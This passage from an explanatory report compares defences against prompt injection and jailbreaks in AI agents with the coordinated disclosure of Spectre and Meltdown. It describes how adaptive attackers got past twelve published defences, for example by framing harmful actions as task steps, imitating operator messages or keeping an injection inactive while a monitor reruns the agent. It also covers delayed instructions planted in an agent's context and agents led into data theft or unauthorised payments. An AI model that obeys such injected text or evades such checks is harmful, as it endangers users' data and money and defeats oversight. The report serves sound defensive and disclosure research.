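Looser versions of the same idea are easier to get around. In a plan-then-execute design, the agent makes its plan before reading untrusted text and doesn't revise it afterwards. Brodt and colleagues describe how attackers responded with delayed instructions. The hostile text makes the agent write a command into the main model's context that takes effect later, for example when the user next says thanks. By then the agent is working on a new request, and the command is in text that the main model treats as trusted.

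Agents that pass work to one another can also pass on hostile text. EconoTimes' *Multi-CaMeL Records 0% Attack Success in AI Agent Benchmark* reports that James Peters-Gill and colleagues extended CaMeL to groups of agents in 2026. No attack succeeded on their benchmark. On another benchmark, the system's task completion rate was 3.2 percentage points lower than that of a system with separate safeguards on each agent.

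OpenAI limits harm in a less restrictive way. Its engineers look for combinations of a source, through which an attacker can influence the agent, and a sink, an action that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. Safe Url checks whether a web request would reveal to a third party what the assistant learned in the conversation. If so, ChatGPT shows the user the information and asks for consent, or blocks the request. This would address leaks like EchoLeak at the point where data leaves. But Safe Url works only if it detects the leak, so it offers weaker assurance than a program with no step that sends data.

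### How adaptive attackers broke twelve defences

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions, is the most thorough test of such defences so far. The researchers argued that developers usually tested a defence on a fixed list of old attacks, or with a generic search that ignored how the defence worked, whereas a real attacker studies the defence first. They therefore adapted their attacks to each of twelve published defences and used as much computing power as they needed.

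Nasr and colleagues automated their attacks with a loop in which a program proposes candidate texts, scores each by how close it brings the target to the attacker's goal, and uses the best to produce the next batch. They ran versions of this loop that used gradients (as in the suffix search), reinforcement learning, or a genetic algorithm in which a language model suggested the changes. They also held an online contest in which more than 500 people attacked the defences by hand.

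| Defence | Method | Success of adaptive attacks (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text with special delimiters | Over 95 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95 |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt found by automated search | 96 to 98 |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | 100 |
| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | 100 |
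| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 96 |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classifiers | Over 90 |
| PIGuard | Classifier | 71 |
| Data Sentinel | Tests whether the input disrupts a secret task | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Reruns the agent without the user's request and looks for the same tool commands | 76, or 95 if the attacker knows the defence |

The attack success rates originally reported for most of these defences were near zero. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, for example, let through as few as 1 per cent of AgentDojo's fixed attacks, and MetaSecAlign let through 2 per cent.

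The successful attacks exploited gaps in each defence. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's task, so attackers presented the harmful action as a necessary step in that task. They got past StruQ by imitating messages from the system's operator, and past the classifiers by describing the harmful action as routine company procedure. MELON detects an injection when two runs match, so they added a condition that kept the injection inactive during the second run.

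Human attackers did better than automated ones. On a selected set of cases, the genetic search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while at least one contestant succeeded in every case. The opposite had been true of image classifiers, where simple algorithms beat human attackers.

These results show that a low success rate on known attacks is poor evidence of security. Nasr and colleagues add that even when a good test fails to break a defence, that doesn't prove the defence is robust. The results do not show how often an ordinary attacker would get through, because the tests deliberately ignored the attacker's costs, and the search against the classifiers had access to each classifier's score, which an outsider often can't see. Nasr and colleagues accept that classifiers are useful against unsophisticated attacks. The twelve defences also did not include a design like CaMeL.

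The researchers attribute the failure of StruQ and MetaSecAlign to training on a fixed set of attacks, which had also failed in image recognition. Image-recognition developers achieved meaningful robustness when they searched for new attacks throughout training, though only against the kinds of attack used in the search. OpenAI's loop for Atlas follows this principle, so the researchers' explanation partly supports OpenAI's approach, and the results for StruQ and MetaSecAlign do not necessarily apply to it.

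### Measured success rates in 2026

Newer models resist attacks far better than those of 2025, but the figures developers publish measure different things. These figures appear in system cards, which are released with a model and describe its tests and safeguards.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) reports results from tests with GPT-Red, the company's automated attacker. The model resisted indirect injections in 99.79 per cent of queries, up from 96.23 per cent, which cut the failure rate to about an eighteenth of its earlier level. For direct attempts by users to override the operator's instructions, resistance reached 99.99 per cent. OpenAI also trains its models against GPT-Red, so the test may favour attacks that Astra was trained to resist.

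The security company Gray Swan tested Astra with 1,810 attacks selected from its arena, where people attack AI agents. The attacks covered coding, computer use and other tools, and aimed at harms such as data theft and unauthorised payments. Gray Swan estimated the probability that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed, averaged over the attackers' goals, at 8.5 per cent for Astra and 27.0 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks dated from before Astra's release, so their inventors had not adapted them to it. Attacks adapted to Astra would probably succeed more often.

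Anthropic reports results separately for each setting. VentureBeat took the figures for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, from the model's system card. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of later results, compares that model with Claude Mythos Preview from April.

| Model | Setting | Attack success (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, 200 attempts | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use, one attempt | 17.8 |
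| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use, 200 attempts | 78.6, or 57.1 with safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Browser | 80.41, or 7.43 with safeguards |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Computer use, one attempt | 0.43 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Browser | 0.68, or 0 with safeguards |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan's attacks, 15 attempts | 27.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan's attacks, 15 attempts | 8.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's automated attacker, per query | 0.21 |

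How often attacks succeed can depend more on the setting than on the model. Opus 4.6 withstood every attack in a restricted coding environment but failed in most browser tests without added safeguards from Anthropic. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes a similar pattern for GPT-5.6, which rarely failed when an attack came through the chat but failed more often when it came through tools and outside content. A single attack success rate for a model is therefore of little use to someone deploying it as an agent.

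A result of zero also does not show that the true rate is zero. The 0.68 per cent rate for Mythos Preview represents one success in 148. If the true rate with safeguards were 2 per cent, 148 independent trials would still have about a 5 per cent chance of producing no successes.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, states that the model matched or outperformed Claude Opus 5 on every prompt injection test reported. In tests of agents without production safeguards, however, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic evaluated.

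OpenAI tested Astra's resistance to jailbreaks with a fixed set of prompts that attacker models had written to defeat earlier GPT models. Half the prompts came from an attacker that was not used in Astra's training, which makes this a better test of whether resistance generalises. OpenAI ran the tests without the classifiers that users would also face. In a separate account of Astra's safeguards, OpenAI reports that the model refused 91.5 per cent of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

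A refusal rate of this kind does not show whether there is a universal jailbreak, one that works for many different requests. If 8.5 per cent of attacks succeed, the successes could be scattered, or they could all come from one method that works every time. The second case would be much worse because users could share the method. OpenAI says it used intensive automated searches to find universal jailbreaks and improved its classifiers' coverage of them. Anthropic, which reports the results of its search for Opus 5.5 by severity, says it found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

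### The effect of repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

```
1 − (1 − p)^n
```

If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. The chance passes one half at the 69th attempt. A defence that lowers the rate to 0.1 per cent reduces the chance of success within 100 attempts to about 10 per cent, but 693 attempts bring it back to one half. The attacker therefore needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success. This helps if attempts are expensive or conspicuous, but only a little if a program can make them for almost nothing.

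In practice, repeated attempts are not independent. Attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time on a single attempt. If attempts were independent, at least one of eight would succeed with probability 79 per cent, but the attacker needed 200 attempts to reach 78.6 per cent. This is probably because some goals were easy to achieve and others nearly impossible, so retrying the hard ones added little. In the extreme case, an average success rate of 1 per cent could mean that attacks on one goal in a hundred always succeed and attacks on the rest never do. A hundred attempts at each goal would then still achieve only 1 per cent of the goals.

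Attempts can also depend on each other in a way that helps the attacker. Someone who learns from each refusal has a better chance on the next attempt, which is how the adaptive attacks of Nasr and colleagues worked. The defender can respond by suspending the account or training the model on the attack. An attacker who can download the model avoids both responses, because nobody else sees the failed attempts.

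For indirect injections, the number of victims matters more than the number of attempts on each. Suppose 10,000 assistants read a poisoned page that has a 0.21 per cent chance of succeeding against each, which is Astra's failure rate against GPT-Red. The attacker can expect 21 successes. The average is the same if the outcomes are correlated, but the actual number is less predictable, because the page might work against nearly every assistant with a certain configuration and no others.

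Attacks on processors are also probabilistic. Interrupt injection, for example, usually misses its gap, so the attacker has to keep trying. Randomness alone therefore doesn't distinguish language models from Spectre. In both cases, an attack that usually fails can be dangerous if the attacker can repeat it with little effort.

### What the defences cost

The extra computing and delay fall on different people. Adversarial training requires a great deal of computing before a model's release but adds no extra step when someone uses it. A classifier processes text for every request, and a check on the input may delay the answer. MELON runs the agent twice. OpenAI monitors all of Astra's tool use for signs of misbehaviour and acknowledges that this requires significant computing.

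Wrongly blocked requests are the side effect of safeguards that users notice most. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic chose a temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks while it works to reduce its classifiers' false alarms. It also sells Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which its *System Card* (2026) describes as configurations of the same model, with Fable having extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. The difference between their scores therefore shows how much the safeguards reduce performance. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because the cybersecurity safeguards interfered with tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

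When these safeguards intervene, they can pass the task to an older model. This spares the user a blank refusal, but the fallback model can be a weak point. According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests ran on it.

Asking the user for approval takes time and attention. OpenAI gives its agents a written policy on when to pause for confirmation, for example before a purchase. It tested the policy in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, which is a broader test than one for prompt injection. The policy reduced harmful outcomes from 18.8 to 8.0 per cent of cases for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4 to 3.0 per cent for Astra, which was already more careful. The policy works only if the model follows it, so an injection that changes the model's behaviour might also make it skip the confirmation. Software that blocks a purchase until the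 user clicks to approve it avoids this weakness, though the user may still click without reading.

These drawbacks can shrink as models improve. OpenAI found that Astra handled harmful requests more safely than its predecessors and refused fewer harmless ones. But better training only lowers the failure rate. To get a guarantee, a developer has to enforce the limit with ordinary software, as CaMeL does, or withhold access. An agent that is not logged in to the user's bank account can't transfer money from it, whatever an injection tells it to do. Such guarantees are narrow, and they are only as good as the software and policies that enforce them. They also keep a general-purpose assistant from doing some of the tasks people want it for.

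### What developers say about permanence and remaining risk

OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and compared it to scams and social engineering. It expected to work on the problem for years and said the nature of the attack made deterministic security guarantees "challenging". It said it aimed to make attacks more difficult and costly. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, reported that experts called the risks "a feature not a bug".

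In March 2026, OpenAI's engineers recommended treating an agent like a customer service employee. Some callers will deceive the employee, so the employer limits the refunds the employee can issue. The engineers expected a maximally intelligent model to resist social engineering better than a person would, but noted that using one would not always be feasible or affordable.

The Decoder criticised the comparison with scams because a company can train its staff to recognise a scam, but only the developer can repair the model. The comparison therefore shifts responsibility to users or suggests that they should accept the failures. OpenAI's advice for Atlas gives this criticism some support. The company asks users to stay logged out where possible, check confirmation requests carefully and avoid broad instructions, such as telling the agent to take whatever action their e-mails need. This makes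 Atlas safer but less useful, since much of the agent's purpose is to act in the user's accounts. But OpenAI also worked on the problem itself, as the later fall in Astra's failure rate shows.

For the remaining risk of prompt injection, developers increasingly publish attack success rates by setting and number of attempts, which outsiders can compare and check against their own tests. For jailbreaks, they often rely on a judgement of severity. SecurityWeek reported that when a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information already in public sources. The company also said that a review of recent usage found no evidence that anyone had got around the safeguards to produce genuinely dangerous content. An outsider would need the outputs and the usage records to check either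 statement.

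## The 2017 embargo and its early end

Chip makers and software companies built the first defences against Spectre and Meltdown in secret between June 2017 and January 2018. They planned to publish on 9 January, but outsiders worked out much of Meltdown from changes to Linux, and the companies published on 3 January instead. By then some large companies had been preparing for months, while many smaller ones and the US government had not been told.

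### Several groups find the same flaws

The idea behind the attacks was circulating before anyone made them work. The Daily Herald's *Inside the semiconductor industry's meltdown* reports that Anders Fogh, a malware researcher at the security firm G Data, discussed it in 2016 with Daniel Gruss and Michael Schwarz of Graz University of Technology. Gruss and Schwarz assumed that chip makers would have found such an obvious hole in testing, so they doubted the idea and their team spent little time on it.

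Jann Horn of Google's Project Zero found the flaws on his own in April 2017. Horn writes that the team's report of 1 June covered only the two Spectre variants. The team had considered whether a program could read kernel memory directly, as in Meltdown, but thought it unlikely. It later tested the idea and reported Meltdown before 28 July, when Fogh published a blog post on his own attempt. Fogh had shown that speculative execution continued past the boundary between program and kernel, but he had failed to read any kernel memory, which added to other researchers' doubts.

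Fogh's post led to another discovery in late November. Thomas Prescher, a former Intel engineer at the German company Cyberus Technology, discussed it with friends over dinner in Dresden and had supporting code running by two in the morning. The Graz researchers got a Meltdown attack to work on 3 December. Both groups told Intel at about the same time. On 13 December Intel replied that Horn and others had already reported the problem. Intel was at first reluctant to let the two groups contribute, according to the Daily Herald.

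The secret work on a fix had itself made the Graz researchers suspicious. Earlier in 2017 they had published KAISER, the Linux patch that became kernel page-table isolation, to stop attackers from finding out where the kernel was in memory. In the autumn they noticed that engineers at Google, Amazon and Microsoft were working hard on the patch, sometimes without explaining why. Gruss recalled that Amazon wanted every Linux user to adopt a change that, in its own tests, made some operations take about 400 per cent longer. KAISER's original purpose did not justify such a slowdown, so the researchers suspected a much more serious attack and looked for it. A criminal or an intelligence agency could have reasoned the same way.

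### The widening circle

Project Zero normally gives vendors 90 days before it publishes, which would have set the deadline at 30 August 2017. In a letter to Congress, Intel (2018) said that Project Zero extended the deadline to 9 January 2018 after consulting the companies that were developing mitigations. During the embargo, the chip makers decided whom to tell about the flaws. Matt Linton of Google's incident response team said at the Black Hat security conference in August 2018 that they "owned the embargo".

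This arrangement delayed word to Linton's own team at Google, which learned of the flaws only in mid-July, 45 days after Project Zero reported them to the chip makers. Project Zero avoids giving Google advance notice of flaws in other companies' products, so that nobody can accuse it of favouritism. SearchSecurity's *Meltdown and Spectre disclosure suffered "extraordinary miscommunication"* (2018) reports that Project Zero told the chip makers, about a third of the way through its e-mail, that it had not informed Google and that they were now responsible for informing others. The chip makers missed that passage. They told Microsoft but assumed that Google already knew.

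Collaboration was slow for months after that. At the same conference, Christopher Robinson of Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux to businesses, said the chip makers rarely talked to each other and disliked sharing information. SearchSecurity's *Lessons learned from Meltdown and Spectre disclosure process* (2018) describes two consequences. Work on web browsers began only in late October, when Microsoft told the other companies that it had a working browser attack. Until early November, most information passed through the chip makers rather than directly between the companies writing the defences.

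Chip makers, researchers and a few software companies eventually met in person. Paul Turner, a Google engineer, explained retpoline, the software defence against Spectre variant 2, to Microsoft and others. Eric Doerr, who ran Microsoft's security response centre, called the meeting a turning point.

Red Hat officially learned of the flaws only at the end of November. *The effect of Meltdown and Spectre in our communities* (Edge, 2018) records a panel discussion at a Linux conference. Google engineer Kees Cook said there that he tried to make sure kernel maintainers knew about the flaws by their summit in late October. Benno Rice of FreeBSD, a free operating system, said the BSD projects learned of them about eleven days before the news broke.

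| Who learned | When | Time before publication |
|---|---|---|
| Intel, AMD and Arm | 1 June 2017 | 7 months |
| Google's incident responders | Mid-July | 5½ months |
| Linux kernel maintainers for Intel and AMD chips | Around late October | About 2 months |
| One group of computer makers | 29 November | 5 weeks |
| Red Hat | End of November | About 5 weeks |
| FreeBSD and related systems | Around Christmas | 11 days |
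| US-CERT, CERT/CC and smaller cloud companies | 3 January 2018 | None |

The computer makers received their notice under a non-disclosure agreement, according to a leaked Intel memo described in The Register's *Intel alerted Chinese cloud giants 'before US govt' about CPU bugs* (2018).

### How public patches revealed the flaw

Linux developers normally post proposed changes, and the reasons for them, on public mailing lists. KAISER gave the companies a plausible public reason for isolating kernel memory, so they could develop the defence against Meltdown in the open. On 4 December, Gleixner (2017) posted a reworked series of 60 patches in *x86/kpti*. On 20 December, LWN, a news site for Linux developers, remarked that the work had "all the markings of a security patch being readied under pressure" from a deadline. Ten days later, Corbet (2017) reported in *Kernel page-table isolation merged*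 that Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, had accepted this fundamental change quite late in the preparation of a new release.

On New Year's Day, a software developer who blogged as Python Sweetness pieced together what the patches were for. python sweetness' *The mysterious case of the Linux Page Table Isolation patches* (2018) relied on several clues:

- Changes to memory management usually go through many rounds of argument, but Linux had accepted this one in less than three months.
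- The defence was expensive. One test on an AMD chip showed a 50 per cent slowdown for a simple command that adds up file sizes.
- Somebody had removed comments from the code, and the main document explaining the work was missing.
- The kernel activated the defence at start-up only if it detected an affected processor, as it did for an older flaw in Intel's Pentium chips. This suggested a hardware problem.
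- Microsoft had begun to make a similar change to Windows in November.
- Employees of Intel, Amazon and Google appeared in the correspondence, which suggested a danger to cloud services.

The official reason could not explain the hurry. Hiding the kernel's location was known to be an imperfect defence, and researchers regularly found new ways around it. Torvalds's approval of the patches was another clue for people who followed Linux closely, because he usually blocks patches that slow the kernel down. Cook summed up their reaction as "Wow, Linus is happy with this, something is terribly wrong".

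Python Sweetness correctly inferred that there was an embargoed hardware flaw that mattered to cloud companies, but guessed the wrong mechanism. The post suggested a variant of Rowhammer, an attack that corrupts data in memory chips by accessing them repeatedly. The patches showed what the defenders were protecting and how urgent they thought the problem was, but not how the attack worked.

An AMD engineer had already supplied most of the missing information. On 26 December Lendacky (2017), in *x86/cpu, x86/pti*, proposed turning the new defence off on AMD processors. He explained that they did not allow memory references, "including speculative references", to reach more privileged data when this would cause an exception. AMD had a legitimate reason for the change, since the defence would have slowed its processors unnecessarily. But the explanation implied that other chips did allow such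 references. In SearchSecurity's *Huge coordinated vulnerability disclosure needed for Meltdown*, Jake Williams, founder of the security company Rendition Infosec, said that AMD "basically drew a roadmap to the vulnerabilities".

On 2 January, The Register published an article that drew on Lendacky's message, Fogh's post and the Linux patches. It inferred that Intel chips might speculatively read kernel memory before checking whether the program had permission. The article had outlined Meltdown, but it did not describe Spectre.

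Outsiders soon posted working attack code, and the companies spent a day and a night agreeing on what to say. Intel issued its statement at noon Pacific time on 3 January. Shortly before Intel's conference call, AMD published its own statement, saying that its products faced little or no risk. Project Zero and the other discoverers published their findings the same day, six days earlier than planned.

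The Spectre patches stayed secret for longer because their developers had no cover story. As Cook pointed out, any mention of speculative execution would have given the flaw away. The developers therefore worked in private, and the patches were worse as a result. Jonathan Corbet, LWN's editor, said that they were in poor shape when the embargo ended and that some did not even fix what they were supposed to. Developing the Meltdown defence in public had exposed that flaw early, but it also let many experienced kernel developers improve the defence, a review that the Spectre patches missed.

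### Complaints about who was left out

Soon after the news broke, Microsoft, Google and Amazon could announce that their cloud customers were largely protected, but their smaller competitors could not. Bryan Cantrill, chief technology officer of the cloud company Joyent, complained that others had had "a six-month head start" (*Intel warned Chinese companies of chip flaw before U.S. Government*, a Wall Street Journal report on Fox Business). DigitalOcean was still testing a remedy on 19 January. Katie McLaughlin said on the Linux conference panel that her employer, the hosting company Divio, had to disable many functions and leave its customers' websites read-only.

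Intel had meanwhile told some Chinese customers, including the computer maker Lenovo and the cloud company Alibaba. The US Department of Homeland Security learned of the flaws from news reports, and the White House's top cybersecurity official said that the National Security Agency had not known either. Williams, a former agency employee, considered it a "near certainty" that the Chinese government knew of Intel's conversations, because it routinely monitors such communications. Alibaba called the idea that it had passed on information "speculative and baseless", and Lenovo said that a non-disclosure agreement protected what Intel had told it. Researchers had no evidence that anyone misused the information. The Senate Commerce Committee (2018) nevertheless wrote to the companies to ask whether a foreign government could have exploited the flaws.

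Lenovo makes computers and Alibaba runs a large cloud service, so both had updates to install and a practical reason to know about the flaws early. Leaving out the US government is harder to defend, because its emergency response team, US-CERT, had to advise the public without time to prepare. US-CERT first linked to an advisory stating that only a new processor would fully remove the flaws, and later told users to install patches instead. Both statements were accurate, since replacing the processor was a fix and patching was a mitigation, but someone who read only the first might have thought that patching was pointless.

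Seven companies explained themselves to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. SecurityWeek's *Tech Giants Hit by Meltdown, Spectre Respond to Lawmakers* reports that none had told US-CERT or CERT/CC before publication, and that all considered the process consistent with industry practice. Their reasons differed:

- Intel argued that it sells components and needs its customers to deliver updates, so it told those who could help. Telling more companies would have increased the risk of a leak without speeding up the defences.
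- Google, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel, AMD, Google Respond To US Government Meltdown/Spectre Inquiry*, saw itself as a neutral finder that leaves further notification to the affected vendors and does not analyse the risks of their flaws.
- AMD accepted Google's deadlines and told nobody else.
- Arm pointed out that it licenses designs and does not make chips, so it could only work with its customers.

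Intel's argument applies better to developing mitigations than to deploying them. Joyent and DigitalOcean could not have redesigned a processor, but with notice they could have tested updates before 3 January. The group told in advance may have been too small even for development. Robinson said he had to be "very vocal" to get other commercial Linux companies included, although they helped to develop the defences.

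Intel gave two explanations for not informing the US government. It wrote in its letter that it had planned to brief governments before 9 January, but the leak came first. Reuters' *Intel delayed in informing U.S. officials about chip flaws until made public* (2018) reports that the company also saw no need to inform the authorities because hackers had not exploited the flaws. The second reason is weak because the attacks leave no traces in ordinary logs, so Intel could not have known of every use. Intel also considered the risk to industrial control systems low because they generally do not run outsiders' code. That was reasonable for most such systems, but it did not cover government computers or cloud services.

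Some participants thought the secrecy had worked well. Doerr was surprised that it held for more than six months with thousands of people involved. Cook said the embargo itself was fairly successful and the failures were in the notifications. He argued that users would have waited months for any defence if the news had broken in July. Andrew Huang, a hardware engineer on the same panel, replied that governments probably learned of the flaws at the same time as the companies, by monitoring the channels the companies used. He thought opening the work to the whole community would have produced a stronger response. His claim about governments is speculation. If it is right, the embargo still hid the flaws from less capable attackers, but also from most defenders.

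### Faulty updates

Many of the first updates caused new problems. In his Senate testimony of July 2018, Manion listed these among others:

- Intel's microcode updates made computers unstable.
- Microsoft's first Meltdown updates for Windows 7 and Windows Server 2008 let any user read kernel memory and take complete control of the computer.
- Windows updates left some computers with AMD processors unable to start.
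- Some antivirus programs stopped working on Windows, which could also affect whether a computer received later security updates.
- Some Lenovo computers running SUSE Linux became unusable, and a program for secure remote connections could no longer connect.

The faulty Windows 7 update introduced a worse flaw than Meltdown, which it was meant to address. Meltdown lets an attacker read memory slowly through a side channel, whereas the update gave direct access to it.

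Haste explains only some of these failures. Manion attributed them to the nature of the flaws, the complicated interaction between processors and operating systems, and, in some cases, a lack of time. Intel had known about Spectre since June, and Microsoft since soon afterwards, so six more days might not have prevented their mistakes. Longer notice would probably have helped companies further down the chain more. But even advance warning did not guarantee compatibility. Digital Trends reports that Microsoft had warned several antivirus makers some weeks before publication.

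Because the updates had side effects and reduced speed, Manion advised users to consider carefully whether they needed them. He recommended that operators of safety-critical systems test the updates thoroughly before installing them. Operators who learn of a flaw on the same day as attackers have little time for such testing.

### Manion's argument

Manion judged the process "reasonably successful". Competitors had cooperated, and large software and cloud companies had protected many users at once. He criticised the companies for putting too much weight on preventing a leak. They had followed accepted practice, but he thought they could have informed more vendors and other organisations without changing the rules.

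He argued that notification should follow the supply chain, from originating vendors to downstream vendors. In rare cases, the coordinator should also inform major service providers and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. Spectre and Meltdown were such a case. They were unusually complicated because several chip makers had to develop defences independently, and many other companies then had to build on their work.

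Manion thought embargoes should be shorter when a case involves more parties. Companies work at different speeds, and the first to finish wants to publish while others are still exposed. Some vendors have policies that rule out long secrecy. A coordinator can tell them shortly before publication or, if it can't trust them to cooperate, leave them out. Manion thought a long embargo was unlikely to last in a case as large as Spectre and Meltdown, and public information about the flaws began to appear in November 2017. Corbet (2018) reported in *Notes from the Intelpocalypse* that rumours had been circulating since before LWN first covered the patches that month.

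Manion also considered the surprise itself harmful. People who have never heard of a complicated flaw must understand it before they can decide what to do. In January 2018 many organisations did this at the same time, and neglected security problems that may have been more urgent. He thought the flaws arguably received more attention than the risk warranted. Informing the US government earlier, and possibly other governments, would at least have reduced the surprise.

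Vendors had objected that they must treat governments fairly, since governments are both customers and regulators, and that it is unclear which governments to include. Microsoft's programme gives qualified governments five days' notice, but Spectre and Meltdown became public six days early, so even that would have been too late. Manion did not claim to have a complete answer, but he doubted that one global coordinator could handle every large case, and suggested a more formal network of national coordinators or independent organisations.

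Manion's organisation, CERT/CC, had an interest in this conclusion because it coordinates disclosures and the companies had left it out. It also had relevant experience, since it tells a wider group about flaws than the chip makers did, and Manion knew of only a few resulting leaks across tens of thousands of cases in 30 years. But most of those cases were much smaller than Spectre, so the record doesn't show that CERT/CC could have kept Spectre secret for seven months.

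Congress remained dissatisfied with how the case was handled. In a letter to CERT/CC quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *House and Senate Leaders Request Follow Up on Spectre and Meltdown Vulnerabilities* (2018), the chairmen of the House and Senate committees warned that late notice is especially risky for companies that must test patches extensively before using them. They also worried that imprecise language about the flaws could give companies and users a false sense of security.

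### A toy model of leaks

A simple calculation shows why the size and length of an embargo matter together. The leak rate in it is invented. Suppose 20 organisations know a secret, each has a 0.5 per cent chance of leaking it in any month, and the leaks are independent. The probability that the secret survives is approximately:

```
P(no leak) = exp(−organisations × monthly leak rate × months)
```

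Over six months, the exponent is −20 × 0.005 × 6, or −0.6, so even careful organisations have only about a 55 per cent chance of keeping the embargo.

With 40 organisations, the probability that the embargo holds falls to 30 per cent over six months, but returns to 55 per cent if it lasts three months. This illustrates Manion's rule that broader cases need shorter embargoes, though the engineers may need all six months.

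Telling organisations in stages gives more of them time to prepare, with less risk of a leak than telling them all at the start. Suppose the first 20 organisations know for six months and another 100 learn two weeks before publication. On these assumptions, the late group adds 100 × 0.005 × 0.5, or 0.25, to the expected number of leaks, which lowers the probability that nothing leaks by about 12 percentage points, to about 43 per cent. If all 120 had known from the beginning, that probability would have been less than 3 per cent.

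The real embargo differed from the model in two ways. The risk, which is constant in the model, rose sharply once the defences became visible in Linux. Outsiders could also find the flaw themselves, as Cyberus did, so the secret could come out without any organisation breaking its promise. Excluding more companies would not have prevented such rediscovery, and only a shorter embargo reduces the risk of it. If rediscovery added a risk of 5 per cent a month to the original example, the chance of keeping the secret for six months would fall from 55 to about 41 per cent.

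### Linux's process for hardware flaws

Linux already had a procedure for reporting software flaws privately, but Cook said it was not meant for hardware. Kernel developers discussed the gap at their 2018 summit in Edinburgh and adopted a new process the following year. Gleixner (2019) introduced it in *Documentation/process* and accepted that most of the work would still have to happen in private.

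A chip maker or researcher begins by writing to a small hardware security team, whose members work for the non-profit Linux Foundation rather than for a hardware vendor. The Linux kernel documentation's *Embargoed hardware issues* sets out what happens next:

1. The team creates an encrypted mailing list for the case and names the developers who should learn of it first.
2. The reporting party lists everyone else who knows or should know, so that the developers can contact them and ask for their experts.
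3. The developers write and review patches on a private list and store them where only participants have access.
4. They may bring in further experts at any time. If an expert does not belong to an organisation already on the list, the reporting party has five working days to raise a compelling objection, and silence counts as consent.
5. The parties agree on a date, and the developers then publish the patches for everyone at once.

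The team is not a formal body and cannot sign non-disclosure agreements, so it offers a memorandum of understanding in which developers promise to keep the information confidential. Anyone who breaks the promise is excluded from the current case and all future ones, which the documentation calls a highly effective deterrent. Some companies had been reluctant to rely on this. Gleixner quoted an employee of a hardware company whose manager did not want to "bet his job on the list keeping things secret". He added that this company had leaked many times and the kernel's security team never had.

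The embargo should last only as long as the parties need to develop, test and prepare their mitigations. The documentation specifically rules out extending it to suit a conference talk. Linux keeps changing during the embargo, so a longer one means more work to keep the secret patches compatible.

Several of these rules address failures from 2017. With a list of informed parties, the chip makers would have seen that Google's responders were missing. The right to bring in experts makes it harder for a vendor to exclude the people who can write a good defence, and private storage keeps unfinished patches out of public view. Small cloud companies gain less. Linux gives no advance notice of a release, so they receive the patches at the same time as everyone else, while a large competitor that helped write them has already had time to prepare. The process also depends on somebody contacting the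 Linux team early.

When Trujillo and Yan reported interrupt injection in 2026, the Linux kernel maintainers learned of it about a month after AMD and Intel did. In 2017 the gap was almost five months. AMD still took six months to publish its bulletin, so telling the maintainers earlier did not shorten the wait much.

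## What an embargo can achieve for a language-model flaw

The companies that kept Spectre and Meltdown secret planned to publish when patches were ready. A language-model flaw may never get such a patch, so an embargo on it needs a different purpose and end point. One month after Spectre became public, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) asked in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* what the equivalent of patching would be for AI systems, whom the finder of a flaw should notify, and how far ahead of publication. They also asked whether people should presume AI systems vulnerable until proven secure, which might make private disclosure unnecessary.

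*Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) summarises a July 2022 workshop where experts from industry, universities and government discussed the same problem. Engineers often think of patching a model as retraining it until the flaw is gone. Retraining can be expensive, make the model worse at ordinary tasks and introduce new flaws. For one type of flaw, researchers found that meeting a formal definition of a patch did not guarantee that the flaw was gone. Flaws in the software around the model are easier to repair, and an input filter may be enough.

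One workshop participant thought that unpatchable flaws might call for more secrecy, because publishing them exposes people to attack. Another thought that temporary secrecy benefits society mainly by encouraging vendors to produce a patch, and that if no patch is coming, users should learn of the flaw so that they can protect themselves. The workshop reached no consensus on whether or how to change coordinated disclosure.

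Both arguments depend on what people can do without a patch. Musser and colleagues point out that machine-learning engineers rarely distinguish patching from mitigation, or from remediation, which includes switching a system off. The practical question for an embargo is which mitigations people can prepare only while the flaw is secret.

### Private warnings from 2023 to 2026

Before publishing their suffix attack in 2023, Zou and colleagues told OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose commercial models they had tested, though their ethics statement gives no dates for the notice. They expected the examples in their paper to stop working as a result, but did not know whether anyone could adequately address the underlying weakness. They then published the research in full, because the technique was simple, similar ones had already appeared, and any dedicated team could have found it. Handwritten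 jailbreaks were also circulating widely, so the researchers expected publication to add little harm for the time being. The companies had time to block particular strings, but the paper then showed everyone how to make new ones.

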